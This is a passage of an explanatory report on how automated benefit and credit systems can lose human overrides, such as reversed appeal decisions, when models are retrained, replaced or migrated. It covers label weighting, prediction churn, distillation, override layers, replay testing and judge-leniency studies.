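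In the main test, 92 users chose among 15 tags for films. Averaged across users, Jev-DLC predicted 44.83% of their choices correctly, compared with 39.44% for the fixed model alone and 42.40% for the fixed model with the user's last four interactions in its prompt. The 2.43-point lead over the model with recent interactions could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval, −1.33 to 6.30, includes zero.

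Most of the improvement over the fixed model may come from simple counting. A method that only counted each user's earlier tags, with more weight on recent ones, reached 43.87%. Jev-DLC did better once it had feedback, and after at least two earlier responses it was right 56.07% of the time, compared with 41.58% for the fixed model. It was less useful when the options kept changing. On news articles it reached 29.74%, slightly above the fixed model's 28.04% but below the 31.30% of a method that stores an average of the user's past choices.

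Jev-DLC learns preferences rather than entitlements. Someone who has chosen drama five times will probably like it again, but a claimant who wins an appeal has established that she met certain conditions at a certain time. The numbers contain no reason, evidence or date, so a reviewer could not use them to find out why she won, and they have no place for a change condition. They also work with only one version of the model, so replacing the model means resetting or converting them.

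The system learns from acceptances as well as corrections, so if caseworkers approve recommendations without looking, each approval could push the scores back towards the decision that an appeal had reversed. A state like this is better suited to a caseworker's own habits, such as the order in which she likes to see documents, because if the system guesses wrong she only has to make an extra click.

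## Keeping overrides when the model is retrained or replaced

An agency that replaces its model may have to discard corrections that work only with the old one, such as the user numbers in Jev-DLC. Adding each override to the training data might not preserve it in later models, because a model learns patterns from many cases and one corrected case hardly changes a pattern.

### One correction among 200 denials

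Suppose the agency trains its model on past decisions, including those for 200 claimants who had a stable spinal injury, no hospital visits that year, and otherwise identical files. The system classified all 200 as ineligible. One of them, the woman from the earlier examples, won her appeal, so the agency changes her label from "ineligible" to "eligible".

A model that fits these data closely will estimate a claimant's chance of being eligible at 0.5%, because 1 in 200 of the labels is "eligible". If the system stops payments when the estimate is below 50%, she will lose hers again at the next review.

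The agency could give her case more weight. If it counts *w* times, the estimate becomes *w*/(*w* + 199), which reaches 50% only when *w* is 199. With the more cautious threshold of 25%, her case needs a weight of 67. At either threshold, the model then approves all 200 claimants, because nothing in their files distinguishes them. That is the right result if the model handles missing hospital visits wrongly, but not if she won because of a letter about her own operation.

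The weight also has to keep growing. If the system denies another 200 such claims next year and the agency adds them to the training data, her case needs a weight of 399 to reach 50%. Retraining can therefore cause override decay even if nobody changes her label.

A field for the surgeon's letter would let a model tell the woman apart from the others. But developers usually prevent models from learning rules from single cases, because most such rules are noise. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, and its developer might require at least 20 past cases in each group. The woman would share her group with at least 19 others, and if all of them had lost their benefits, her estimated chance of keeping hers would be at most 5%.

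The other 199 labels are also weaker evidence than they look, because they record the system's own unchecked decisions. If ten of the 200 claimants had appealed and won, the estimate would still be only 5%, even if the other 190 were just as eligible.

The reviewer's reason is more useful here than a larger weight. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes feedback about particular cases from feedback about a general concept. Conceptual feedback can be used in weak supervision, where an expert states a rule and software uses it to provisionally label many unlabelled cases. If the reviewer found that people with stable injuries have no reason to visit a hospital, the agency could treat the other 199 labels as unknown and reassess them under that rule. Chen and colleagues found that researchers rarely ask non-technical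 experts for such rules, and that experts may struggle to state them in a form software can use.

### Reversed decisions that stay in the data

When an appeal reverses a decision, the agency may leave the original label in its training data. This can happen if it builds that data from a log of initial decisions and keeps appeal results in another system. The model then learns the reversed decision as if it were correct. For example, a model trained on the initial US decisions to end disabled workers' benefits in fiscal year 2016 would learn all of them as correct, although about half were overturned on appeal.

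Appeals can also finish long after the agency has assembled the training data. MK's case was still unresolved 33 months after the UK government stopped his award. An agency therefore has to update old labels before each retraining, including those in any copies it gave a vendor. Credit bureaus need to do the same with suppressed debts.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways a decision can feed back into the system that made it. In one, the decision determines which data the model trains on. For instance, a lender gets repayment data only for the people it lends to.

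When a worker at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County rejects the tool's recommendation to investigate, nobody visits the family, so there is no finding to support the worker's judgment. A model trained only on investigated calls would learn nothing from the override, even if the override was correct.

Pagan and colleagues use the term "feature feedback loop" for cases where a decision changes a recorded characteristic, such as "previously flagged for fraud", that the model later uses as an input. Suppose a system flagged 1,000 people last year and investigators cleared 500 of them. This year 5% of the cleared people break the rules, compared with 35% of the others. A model whose only input is "previously flagged" gives all 1,000 a risk of 20%, four times the true rate for the cleared people. Investigators are then more likely to examine them again, and each new flag makes their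 records look worse.

The Dutch tax administration kept a list of suspected fraud, known as FSV, until 2020. In 2022 the country's data protection authority fined the administration €3.7 million over the list, partly because some entries were wrong or out of date. Staff consulted the list directly, but a model that used it as an input would have inherited the same errors.

The simplest remedy is to delete the flag when a human reverses it. The agency could also replace it with "flagged and cleared", so that the model can learn whether such people differ from everyone else. But if they had a slightly higher risk, the agency would be holding a withdrawn decision against them.

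Some effects of a reversed decision are harder to remove. Pagan and colleagues note that charging a risky borrower more interest makes her more likely to default, which then appears to confirm the prediction that she would. A claimant who wrongly loses her benefit for six months may likewise fall behind on her rent. The agency's mistake caused the debt, but the debt is real, so the agency has no false record to correct.

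### Accurate models that disagree about individuals

Even if the training data are clean, a new model will decide some cases differently. *Prediction churn* is the share of cases in which two versions of a model give different answers. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) shows that churn can vary widely for the same gain in accuracy. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. If the new model keeps all the old one's correct answers and fixes a few errors, churn is only 1%. If it fixes all the old model's errors but makes new ones elsewhere, churn is 19%, because 10% of cases improve and 9% get worse.

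A *negative flip* is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Retraining alone can produce many of them. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* that had the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those changes were for the worse, replacing one model with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of the images.

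Churn is lower, though still significant, on data closer to benefit decisions. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues trained neural networks on census, credit and mortgage data. When the second model was trained on 5% more data than the first, 0.7% to 2.9% of predictions changed. When it was trained on twice as much data, 4.2% to 5.8% changed. The models ranked people by risk about equally well throughout.

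Language models can change much more. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions to successive versions of two small open models, ten times each, to separate real changes from random variation. Llama's accuracy rose by only 1.6 percentage points between versions 3 and 3.1, but it became reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Qwen 3 was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 overall but got worse at law. (The number of questions on which Qwen got worse was within the range that chance could produce.)

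An average churn rate may understate how much retraining changes predictions for people who have appealed. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) found in simulations that retraining changed predictions most for people at intermediate risk, and many disputed cases probably fall in that range.

### Training a new model to agree with the old one

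The main methods for reducing churn make the new model imitate the old one. Cormier and colleagues do this by changing the training labels. With their default settings, if the old model was right about a case, the new label is halfway between the old model's prediction and the correct value. If the old model was wrong, the new label is half the correct value, for example 0.5 instead of 1.

They tested this with three kinds of model on three datasets. Churn fell in all nine tests, usually by about 20% and at most by 46%, while accuracy changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points. Lower churn also makes an update easier to evaluate. In the example where accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, somebody would have to check only ten changed cases to establish that the new model is better if churn is 1%, but almost 1,000 if it is 19%.

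Yan and colleagues use distillation, which trains a new model on the old one's outputs as well as on the correct labels. Their version, *focal distillation*, adds this penalty for each training case:

(*α* + *β* × *c*) × *D*

*D* measures how far the new model's output is from the old one's, and *c* is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. When *α* is 1 and *β* is 5, the new model's penalty for departing from a correct answer is six times its penalty for departing from a wrong one.

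They trained the same small classifier twice on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared several methods:

| Method | Negative flips | New model's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 6.44% | 30.29% |
| Extra weight on cases the old model got right | 5.72% | 29.34% |
| Focal distillation | 2.35% | 30.47% |
| Averaging 16 models in each version | 1.70% | 25.98% |

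Averaging works best but requires about 16 times as much computing for every decision. The extra weight helped little here and raised negative flips from 7.77% to 11.07% on a second dataset, of plants and animals. Stronger imitation can also increase negative flips, which rose to 6.94% on ImageNet when *β* was raised to 20.

None of this necessarily protects overrides. By definition, the old model got an overridden case wrong, so repeating the mistake doesn't count as a negative flip, and a new model with no negative flips could still lose every override.

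Imitating the old model may even make overrides more likely to be lost. Focal distillation still pulls the new model slightly towards the old one's wrong answers, and Cormier and colleagues' method gives the corrected label only half its usual weight. Yan and colleagues tried imitating the old model only where it was right, but negative flips then fell only to 5.25%. An agency could instead switch off imitation for overridden cases, which are usually few, and keep it for the rest.

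It should also compare the new model's outputs with the old system's final decisions, including any overrides, rather than with the old model's outputs. A lost override then counts as a negative flip.

Another approach is to keep the old model running and combine its outputs with the new model's. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023) report in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* that this reduced churn more than any existing method they tested. But combining the models does not help the woman with the spinal injury if both handle missing hospital visits incorrectly.

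An agency could also use the old model only for cases where the new one seems likely to do worse. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) examined small open language models for warning signs such as low confidence or a large difference between the two versions' outputs. No sign worked best across all tasks and updates. When they sent the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model, accuracy clearly improved in only one of three tests, because the old model also got some cases wrong that the new one had got right.

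Training extra models gives a better warning of which predictions may change. Watson-Daniels and colleagues trained several near-equal versions of the first model and noted where they disagreed. For ordinary neural networks, these cases included 73–85% of the predictions that changed after a small data update and 47–68% of those that changed after a large one. On all eight datasets in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), even one extra training run identified unstable predictions better than a single model's own uncertainty did.

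These warnings are most useful for claimants whose cases nobody has reviewed. The agency already knows which cases people have overridden, so it can run those cases through the new model before releasing it.

### Weights, constraints and a separate layer

An agency can try to preserve overrides by weighting their labels, by constraining the new model's answers, or by applying them in a layer outside the model:

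| | Weighted labels | Constraints on overridden cases | Override layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for other people | May improve or worsen for everyone with a similar file | May worsen if the model has to bend around unusual cases | Unchanged |
| Upkeep | New weights as the data grow | A check of every constraint at each retraining | Current scopes, change conditions and match keys |
| Effect of a mistaken override | Spreads to similar people until the next retraining | Lasts until the next retraining and may spread | Stays within the rule's scope, and staff can remove it at once |

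A constraint is stricter than a weight because it sets the result instead of encouraging it. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) explains that researchers have written model updates as a constrained problem, in which negative flips must be zero or stay below a limit. In practice, they relaxed the limit into a form of distillation, so it no longer guaranteed the result.

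A strict constraint that the new model must reproduce every override may be impossible to satisfy. If the woman's file is identical to 199 others, no model can approve her and deny them. A limit on the share of overrides the model may lose avoids this problem but leaves some people unprotected. If an agency with 5,000 overrides allows the new model to lose 2% of them, 100 people may lose their benefits again. They will probably be the people with the most unusual cases, which are hardest for a model to fit.

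A flexible model may also satisfy the constraint by memorising the exact file. A year later the woman is older and has a few new records, so the constraint no longer covers her file and the model may score it quite differently. The agency could reduce this risk by adding copies of the file that change her age or include irrelevant records, much as developers add rotated copies of photographs when training image models.

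If the model is simple enough, fixing a wrong rule directly may be better than either method. Chen and colleagues describe tools that let experts edit a model's weights without retraining it. If the model adds up points, the agency could stop subtracting them for missing hospital visits when the injury is stable. This would help all 200 claimants without anyone having to find the right weight for one of them.

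An override layer, such as the binding rule described earlier, is the most reliable way to protect the person who appealed, because retraining doesn't change it. When the new model contradicts an override, an agency's layer could withhold the model's decision and send the case to a reviewer. The method in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* is similar in that it adds an outside check to a model that answers questions about images, and the check can withhold an answer but can't replace it.

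The layer helps only the person who appealed, and it can hide a wrong rule by making the final decisions look right. It can also cause double counting in later training, because each year that it keeps the woman's payment going adds another "eligible" label to the decision log. The agency should mark these labels as copies.

The agency can avoid most of these problems by using an override layer for the claimant and correcting the data or the rule for everyone else. Once it has fixed the rule, it can retire the override. But a new model may approve this woman without having learned the right rule, so the agency should first check that the model also gives the right result for other claimants with stable injuries.

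### A new vendor or data format

A change of vendor can erase many overrides at once if the agency transfers only the current status of each payment.

Some of the training methods also become harder to use. Focal distillation works when the new model has a different design, but it needs the old model's outputs on the training cases. The agency should therefore save these outputs alongside the corrected decisions before the old contract ends. Adam and colleagues' approach needs the old model to keep running on new cases, which the former vendor may not allow. Checking for the warning signs that Sheng and Lu tested requires access to a model's internal workings, which vendors of closed models do not provide.

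Weighted labels are easier to transfer, but the agency has to find new weights because the new vendor's model and the rest of its training data will differ. A vendor that sells one model to many agencies may also refuse to retrain it for one of them.

Adding decision categories causes further flips. For example, a system that could only continue or stop a payment might gain the option to reduce it. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of image categories from 500 to 1,000, focal distillation lowered negative flips only from 8.05% to 7.07%.

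*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this kind of update. During training, it artificially raises the scores of the new categories, so the model has to learn to recognise the old ones by a wider margin. The model also learns from both the old model and a separately trained new one. In an ImageNet test, the method reduced negative flips from 9.15% to about 6%, while focal distillation reduced them to about 8%. One version achieved this without raising the overall error rate. The method would help keep the old system's correct decisions, but overrides would still need separate protection.

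An override layer doesn't need retraining, but someone has to map its fields to those of the new system. Suppose the old system has one medical code for spinal injuries and the new one has four, including one for injuries that are still healing. If the agency maps the old code to all four, the woman's override could continue after her diagnosis changes. If it uses only the most common of the four, her override may no longer match her file. A staff member may have to read the surgeon's letter to choose the right code.

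Mistakes in translating a change condition can be harder to notice. If the condition depends on an operation code that the new system doesn't use, it will never be true, and the override may stay in place indefinitely. If the software treats every transferred record as new medical evidence, the condition will be true for everyone on the first day, and reviewers will receive thousands of cases in which nothing has changed. Keeping the original dates and codes beside the translated ones would let the software separate old evidence from new and let staff correct bad translations.

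## Testing whether overrides persist

If an agency moves its overrides to a new system and mistranslates some of the change conditions, it may not notice until claimants lose their payments again. Testing can reveal the problem earlier, and the agency already has good test cases in the decisions its reviewers have reversed.

### Replaying overridden cases

In a replay test, the agency runs overridden cases through its current system with the facts unchanged and counts how often the system repeats the decision that a human reversed. For the woman with the spinal injury, a tester would restore her file as it stood after the appeal, set the system's date to her next review and run the review. If the system stops her payment, the tester counts the override as lost.

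Moving the test date forward can reveal failures that appear only later, such as when a routine clean-up deletes old case notes. Some overrides should also have ended by the later date. For example, if a surgeon's letter was valid for twelve months and has expired by the next review, the tester should expect the case to reopen.

When a caseworker makes the final decision, the agency should record the system's recommendation and her decision separately. If she rejects a wrong recommendation, the override has held, but the error is a warning that it could be lost in a later decision. She shouldn't know which files are tests, or she may read them more carefully than usual.

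A test case can pass even if the stored override has no effect. Suppose 300 overridden cases all pass, but when the tester removes the overrides and reruns the cases, the system refuses only 60 of them. The model no longer makes the original mistake in the other 240, so only 60 cases tested whether the stored override works.

### Changing one detail at a time

Real files rarely stay the same between cycles, so the agency should also alter one detail at a time and compare the result with that of the unaltered case. The override should hold if the change is irrelevant, but a relevant change should reopen the case so that a reviewer looks at it again before the payment changes.

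| Change to the woman's file | Correct result |
|---|---|
| New case number | Override holds |
| The stranger's wages arrive from a different data supplier | Override holds |
| The surgeon's letter is in a different file format | Override holds |
| Another year without a hospital visit | Override holds |
| An operation improves her movement | Case reopens |
| New wages above the limit that are really hers | Case reopens |

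A reviewer should write down the correct result before the test, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a change was relevant. If two reviewers disagree about a change, the agency should leave that test pair out of its error rates and report how many pairs it left out.

Testers should also combine irrelevant changes that occur together in practice, such as the new supplier and account number a debt gets when a lender sells it.

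The agency should report the rates of lost and stuck overrides separately. A system that never reopens a case would pass every test with an irrelevant change and fail every test with a relevant one. If 540 of 600 tests involved irrelevant changes, this system would score 90% overall.

### How many tests are enough

If each test has an independent probability *p* of losing an override, the chance that *n* tests lose none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* tests without a loss, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

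*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If the system loses no overrides in 300 tests, the bound is about 1%. If it loses one, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and the agency would need 473 tests in total, with no further losses, to bring it back to 1%.

Whether a 1% loss rate is low enough depends on how often the system decides about each person. For 90% of overrides to survive six yearly reviews, the system can lose at most about 1.7% of the remaining overrides at each review. Establishing that rate takes 171 tests with no losses. For 90% to survive a year of weekly checks, the limit is about 0.2% per check, which takes 1,479 tests with no losses.

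These numbers are too optimistic if cases tend to fail together. Suppose the 300 cases are 30 groups of ten almost identical files, and each group passes or fails as a whole. The agency then has only 30 independent tests, and the bound is about 9.5%. Drawing cases at random from all current overrides helps, but a random sample may contain few cases of a rare kind. If the agency has tested only 40 overrides that rest on oral evidence, the bound for that kind is about 7% even if all of them persist.

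A language model may also answer the same case differently each time. If it fails to apply a particular override in 5% of runs, there is a 95% chance that a single replay won't reveal the problem, and a 36% chance that none of 20 replays will (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). Repeated runs of one case show how stable the result is, but they do not add independent cases to the sample.

### Test records that go through the whole process

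A replay usually tests only the software that makes the decision. At Equifax, the system lost deletions and corrections in other places, such as when it kept no trace of a deleted debt or let a supplier's batch file overwrite a correction. To find faults like these, an agency can send *seeded records*, which describe invented people or accounts, through the whole process:

1. A tester creates a claimant with a stranger's wages in her file, and the system stops her payment.
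2. The tester objects, and a reviewer who doesn't know about the test restores the payment.
3. The tester sends the same wages again in an ordinary batch upload.
4. After the next scheduled review, the tester checks the payment, the letter to the claimant and what a caseworker would see on the screen.

The seeded records should cover every route by which an error can return. A credit bureau would need to test a debt that comes back from the original supplier, one that comes back from a debt buyer, a corrected field that a batch file overwrites, and a duplicate account. Some records should also stay in the system for years, because a debt may return only after the bureau has discarded its record of the dispute.

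The agency has to make sure that no money goes to invented claimants and no lender receives a report about them. It should block these payments and reports after the system has decided, because software that can recognise a test record might treat it differently. It also has to keep the test records out of its training data and published statistics.

For yearly reviews, testers can use a copy of the system with its clock set forward, although the copy may lack the live connections through which bad data arrives. An outside auditor generally can't add invented claimants to the system without the agency's permission, but it could recruit people who have recently won a dispute and ask them to check their files every month. These volunteers may not be typical, but they could reveal faults that the agency has never looked for.

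### Before each model update

Before releasing a new model, the agency should run the replay and paired-change tests on it together with the live system's override storage. Checking only for negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new model gets wrong, would miss the overridden cases because the old model got those wrong.

Developers who can see the test cases may adjust the model until it passes them, so the agency should keep some cases hidden and regularly add new ones. It should also investigate each lost override before release, even if the overall loss rate is acceptable, because the cause may be an unusual file or a fault that affects hundreds of people.

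Ordinary software changes need the same tests. In March 2022, according to the CFPB, Equifax put test code into a live scoring system, and some calculations then used a fixed date instead of the current one. Equifax concluded that the fault, which lasted about three weeks, had lowered the scores of more than 600,000 people by at least ten points. Replaying old cases at several dates might have exposed it. The order against Equifax required it to review changes that could materially affect consumer files and to monitor their results, but did not specifically require it to replay past disputes.

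### Checks that already exist

Regulators and researchers have built some checks that partly measure whether overrides persist. The CFPB ordered Equifax to examine a sample of repeat disputes every month and consider whether its dispute process needed changes. The sample could reveal a lost override only if the consumer noticed the error and disputed it again within 90 days of her earlier dispute. Acentra's review of repeated nursing-home terminations has a similar limit because it draws on appeals.

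The synthetic part of TCPA-Bench, an AI benchmark by Feng and colleagues, measures how well a method retains preferences that still hold and how often it follows obsolete ones. Failing to retain a valid preference roughly corresponds to a lost override, and following an obsolete one to a stuck override. No method scored best on both measures, which is another reason to report separate rates for lost and stuck overrides.

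### Following real overrides over time

Tests cover the failures that somebody thought of, while an agency's own records can reveal others. The agency would link each override to all later decisions about the same person and the same question, then plot a *survival curve*, the share of overrides still in effect after each review. In this invented example, it starts with 1,000 overrides:

| Review | Overrides reviewed | Lost | Share surviving so far |
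|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
| Second | 700 | 70 | 81% |
| Third | 400 | 40 | 73% |

Another 200 people dropped out of the records between the first and second reviews, and 230 between the second and third. Some died or moved abroad, and others had not reached their next review when the data ended. Dividing the 210 losses by 1,000 gives a loss of 21%, but this counts the override of everyone who dropped out as having survived all three reviews. The Kaplan–Meier survival curve multiplies the survival rates at each review (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73), which gives a loss of 27%.

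The method works only if the people who dropped out faced the same risk as those who stayed. This assumption may be wrong if, for example, claimants who expect to lose again don't return the next questionnaire. If all 430 people who dropped out had lost their overrides, the total loss would be 64%. Recording why people leave makes the range of possible losses much narrower, because deaths and moves abroad don't count as lost overrides.

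If an override ends because the person's circumstances have changed, the analyst should not count it as lost. For example, if the woman recovers and the agency ends her benefit, the analyst should stop following her override at that date. To decide which endings were justified, a reviewer has to compare the facts at the time of the override with the facts at the later decision.

Plotting losses by calendar date also helps. If many overrides of different ages disappear in the same week, a model update or a data transfer is a likely cause. A steady loss over several years suggests override decay or a weak match key.

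### Repeats that nobody appeals

An agency can count every repeated decision in its records, but it usually learns that one was wrong only if the person appeals again. Suppose an agency makes the same decision again in 400 cases where it had been reversed, and 100 of those people appeal and 70 win. The 70% success rate may be too high as an estimate of how many of the 400 decisions were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. It may also be too low, because some of the sickest people give up, as Mrs S did after her sixth appeal.

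The agency can find out by having reviewers check a random sample of the other 300 decisions. If 24 of 60 sampled decisions are wrong, then about 120 of the 300 are wrong, which brings the total to about 190 out of 400, or 48%.

Without such a sample, we may learn very little from appeal data. Lipschutz cites figures from the health research organisation KFF on Medicare Advantage plans' refusals to approve care in advance. Only 11.5% of the refusals in 2024 were appealed, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. If a successful appeal means that the refusal was wrong, at least 9% of all refusals were wrong (0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 0.09). But if all the unappealed refusals were wrong too, the share would be 98%.

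### Comparing winners with similar people

At each review, some people lose a benefit because they have recovered, whether or not they ever had to appeal. To allow for this, the agency can compare people who won an appeal with people of the same age, condition and review date whom it never wrongly refused. If 12% of the appeal winners lose their benefit at the next review, compared with 5% of the other group, the difference of seven percentage points is a rough estimate of the extra risk that winners face.

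It is probably too high, though. The system refused the winners once, which suggests their cases are closer to the borderline, and borderline cases would be at greater risk even if the agency preserved every override.

Some appeal systems offer a better comparison because they assign cases to judges almost at random. The US Social Security Administration instructs its hearing offices to assign cases generally in rotation, starting with the oldest (*HA 01210.055 Assignment of Service Area Cases to Administrative Law Judges*). GAO estimated that the allowance rate for a typical disability claim could vary by as much as 46 percentage points between judges, although this variation narrowed by five points between fiscal years 2007 and 2015. Two people with equally strong cases can therefore get different results because of which judge they happen to get.

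Researchers first measure how lenient each judge is, using only her other cases, so that a person's own result cannot influence the measure. They then compare everyone whose case went to a lenient judge with everyone whose case went to a strict one, whether they won or lost. In an invented example, out of every 100 people who appealed against the end of their benefit:

| Two years after the appeal | Lenient judges | Strict judges | Difference |
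|---|---|---|---|
| Won the appeal | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Won and receive the benefit | 54 | 37 | 17 |
| Lost but receive the benefit | 6 | 15 | −9 |
| Receive the benefit, total | 60 | 52 | 8 |

The result depended on the judge for 20 of every 100 people. If these 20 people win, 17 (85%) still receive the benefit two years later. If they lose, 9 (45%) receive it anyway, perhaps because they applied again. Winning therefore raises their chance of receiving the benefit at that point by 40 percentage points.

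The 85% is the useful figure for persistence, and the remaining 15% of overrides were either lost or ended for good reason. Someone who looked only at the 40-point effect might wrongly conclude that most overrides had disappeared.

### What judge studies have found

A shrinking gap between people who won an appeal and people who lost can be mistaken for a sign that the wins didn't last. *Disability Benefits, Consumption Insurance, and Household Labor Supply* (Autor, Kostol and colleagues, 2017) followed 14,092 people in Norway who appealed to 75 judges between 1994 and 2005, after people, not software, had refused their new disability claims. Winning raised the chance of receiving the benefit by 99 percentage points after one year, but by only 47 points after four. The effect shrank mainly because many people who had lost applied again and succeeded; winners rarely left the programme.

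In the United States, too, refusals were much less likely to last than awards. French and Song (2012), in *The Effect of Disability Insurance Receipt on Labor Supply*, studied 1.78 million cases that went to 1,497 judges in the 1990s. Of the people a judge refused, 35% obtained benefits within three years, 50% within five and over 60% within ten. By contrast, 0.3% of disabled workers on the programme in 2007 lost their benefits that year because a medical review found them able to work.

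Other researchers have used the same idea to study different outcomes. Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2024) used the random assignment of US disability judges between 2007 and 2015 to study employment and earnings. Cohen and Schnorr compared unemployment claims assigned almost at random to stricter or more lenient offices, and found that approval substantially increased later receipt of unemployment benefit. Their study covered eligibility decisions rather than reversals on appeal. To measure whether overrides persist, researchers would need to record whether the agency later repeated the decision a judge had reversed.

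The method depends on three conditions. The first is that the assignment of cases to judges is close to random. Autor and colleagues checked this and found that 21 characteristics of the people who appealed together explained only about 0.1% of the variation in judges' leniency.

The judge must also affect later decisions only through the result of the appeal. This assumption is harder to accept for persistence than for earnings, because a lenient judge may also write clearer reasons or recommend a later review date, and either could protect the override. The Norwegian judges decided entirely on paper, without meeting the people who appealed, but their written reasons could still influence a later review.

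Finally, lenient judges should approve every case that strict ones would approve. A judge who is generous about back pain but harsh about depression could violate this condition. In *Leniency Designs*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár explain how to test for random assignment and for a version of this condition. They also recommend an estimator that avoids bias when there are many judges.

Even if all three conditions hold, the results apply only to cases on which judges disagree. If a stranger's wages were in the file, every judge would probably remove them, so the results would not show whether that correction persists.

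The method also needs a lot of data. The four-year estimate from Norway is 47 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 31 to 63, even though it is based on more than 13,600 people. Studying terminations in the United States would be difficult because few successful appeals reach a judge, so researchers would probably have to combine many years of data.

An agency testing its own software could create the random variation itself by introducing an override layer office by office in random order. It could then compare recurrence rates between the offices that have the layer and those still waiting for it. This would directly measure the layer's effect, including in cases where all judges agree.

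### What appeal statistics leave out

Official appeal statistics usually can't show whether an override persisted, because they count appeals rather than follow people. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Appeals Reversal Rates* defines the reversal rate as the percentage of cases heard that the appeal body reversed in the appellant's favour, and gives separate rates for claimants and employers. These rates don't show whether someone had already won an appeal on the same question, or what the agency later decided about them. They also leave out wrong decisions that nobody challenged.

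A reversal rate can fall even if first decisions don't improve. If Medicare Advantage plans stopped sending repeat notices, the patients' win rate in Acentra's figures would fall from 48% to about 37%, but the plans would be just as likely to get the first notice wrong.

To measure persistence, an agency needs at least these fields:

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| A pseudonym that stays the same for each person | Linking decisions across years and systems |
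| The date and subject of each decision | Counting recurrences within a stated number of cycles or days |
| The system's recommendation, the final decision and who made it | Separating software errors from human ones |
| The version of the model and rules | Finding losses that follow an update |
| The facts as they stood at each decision | Separating lost overrides from real change |
| The override's date, reason, scope and end | Determining whether it should still apply |
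| Any later appeal and its result | Estimating how many wrong repeats go unchallenged |
| The date and reason a person left the records | Drawing a survival curve |
| The judge or reviewer, and how she got the case | Comparing lenient and strict judges |

Linking records on this scale is feasible. French and Song used Social Security numbers to combine seven government datasets, which let them follow people for ten years after their cases went to a judge. The CFPB required Equifax to be able to export its dispute records in files that analysts can link.

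The facts as they stood at each decision may be the hardest field to obtain, because systems often overwrite old values when they update a file. Without those facts, an agency can still calculate a recurrence rate, but it can't tell how many of the repeated decisions were justified.
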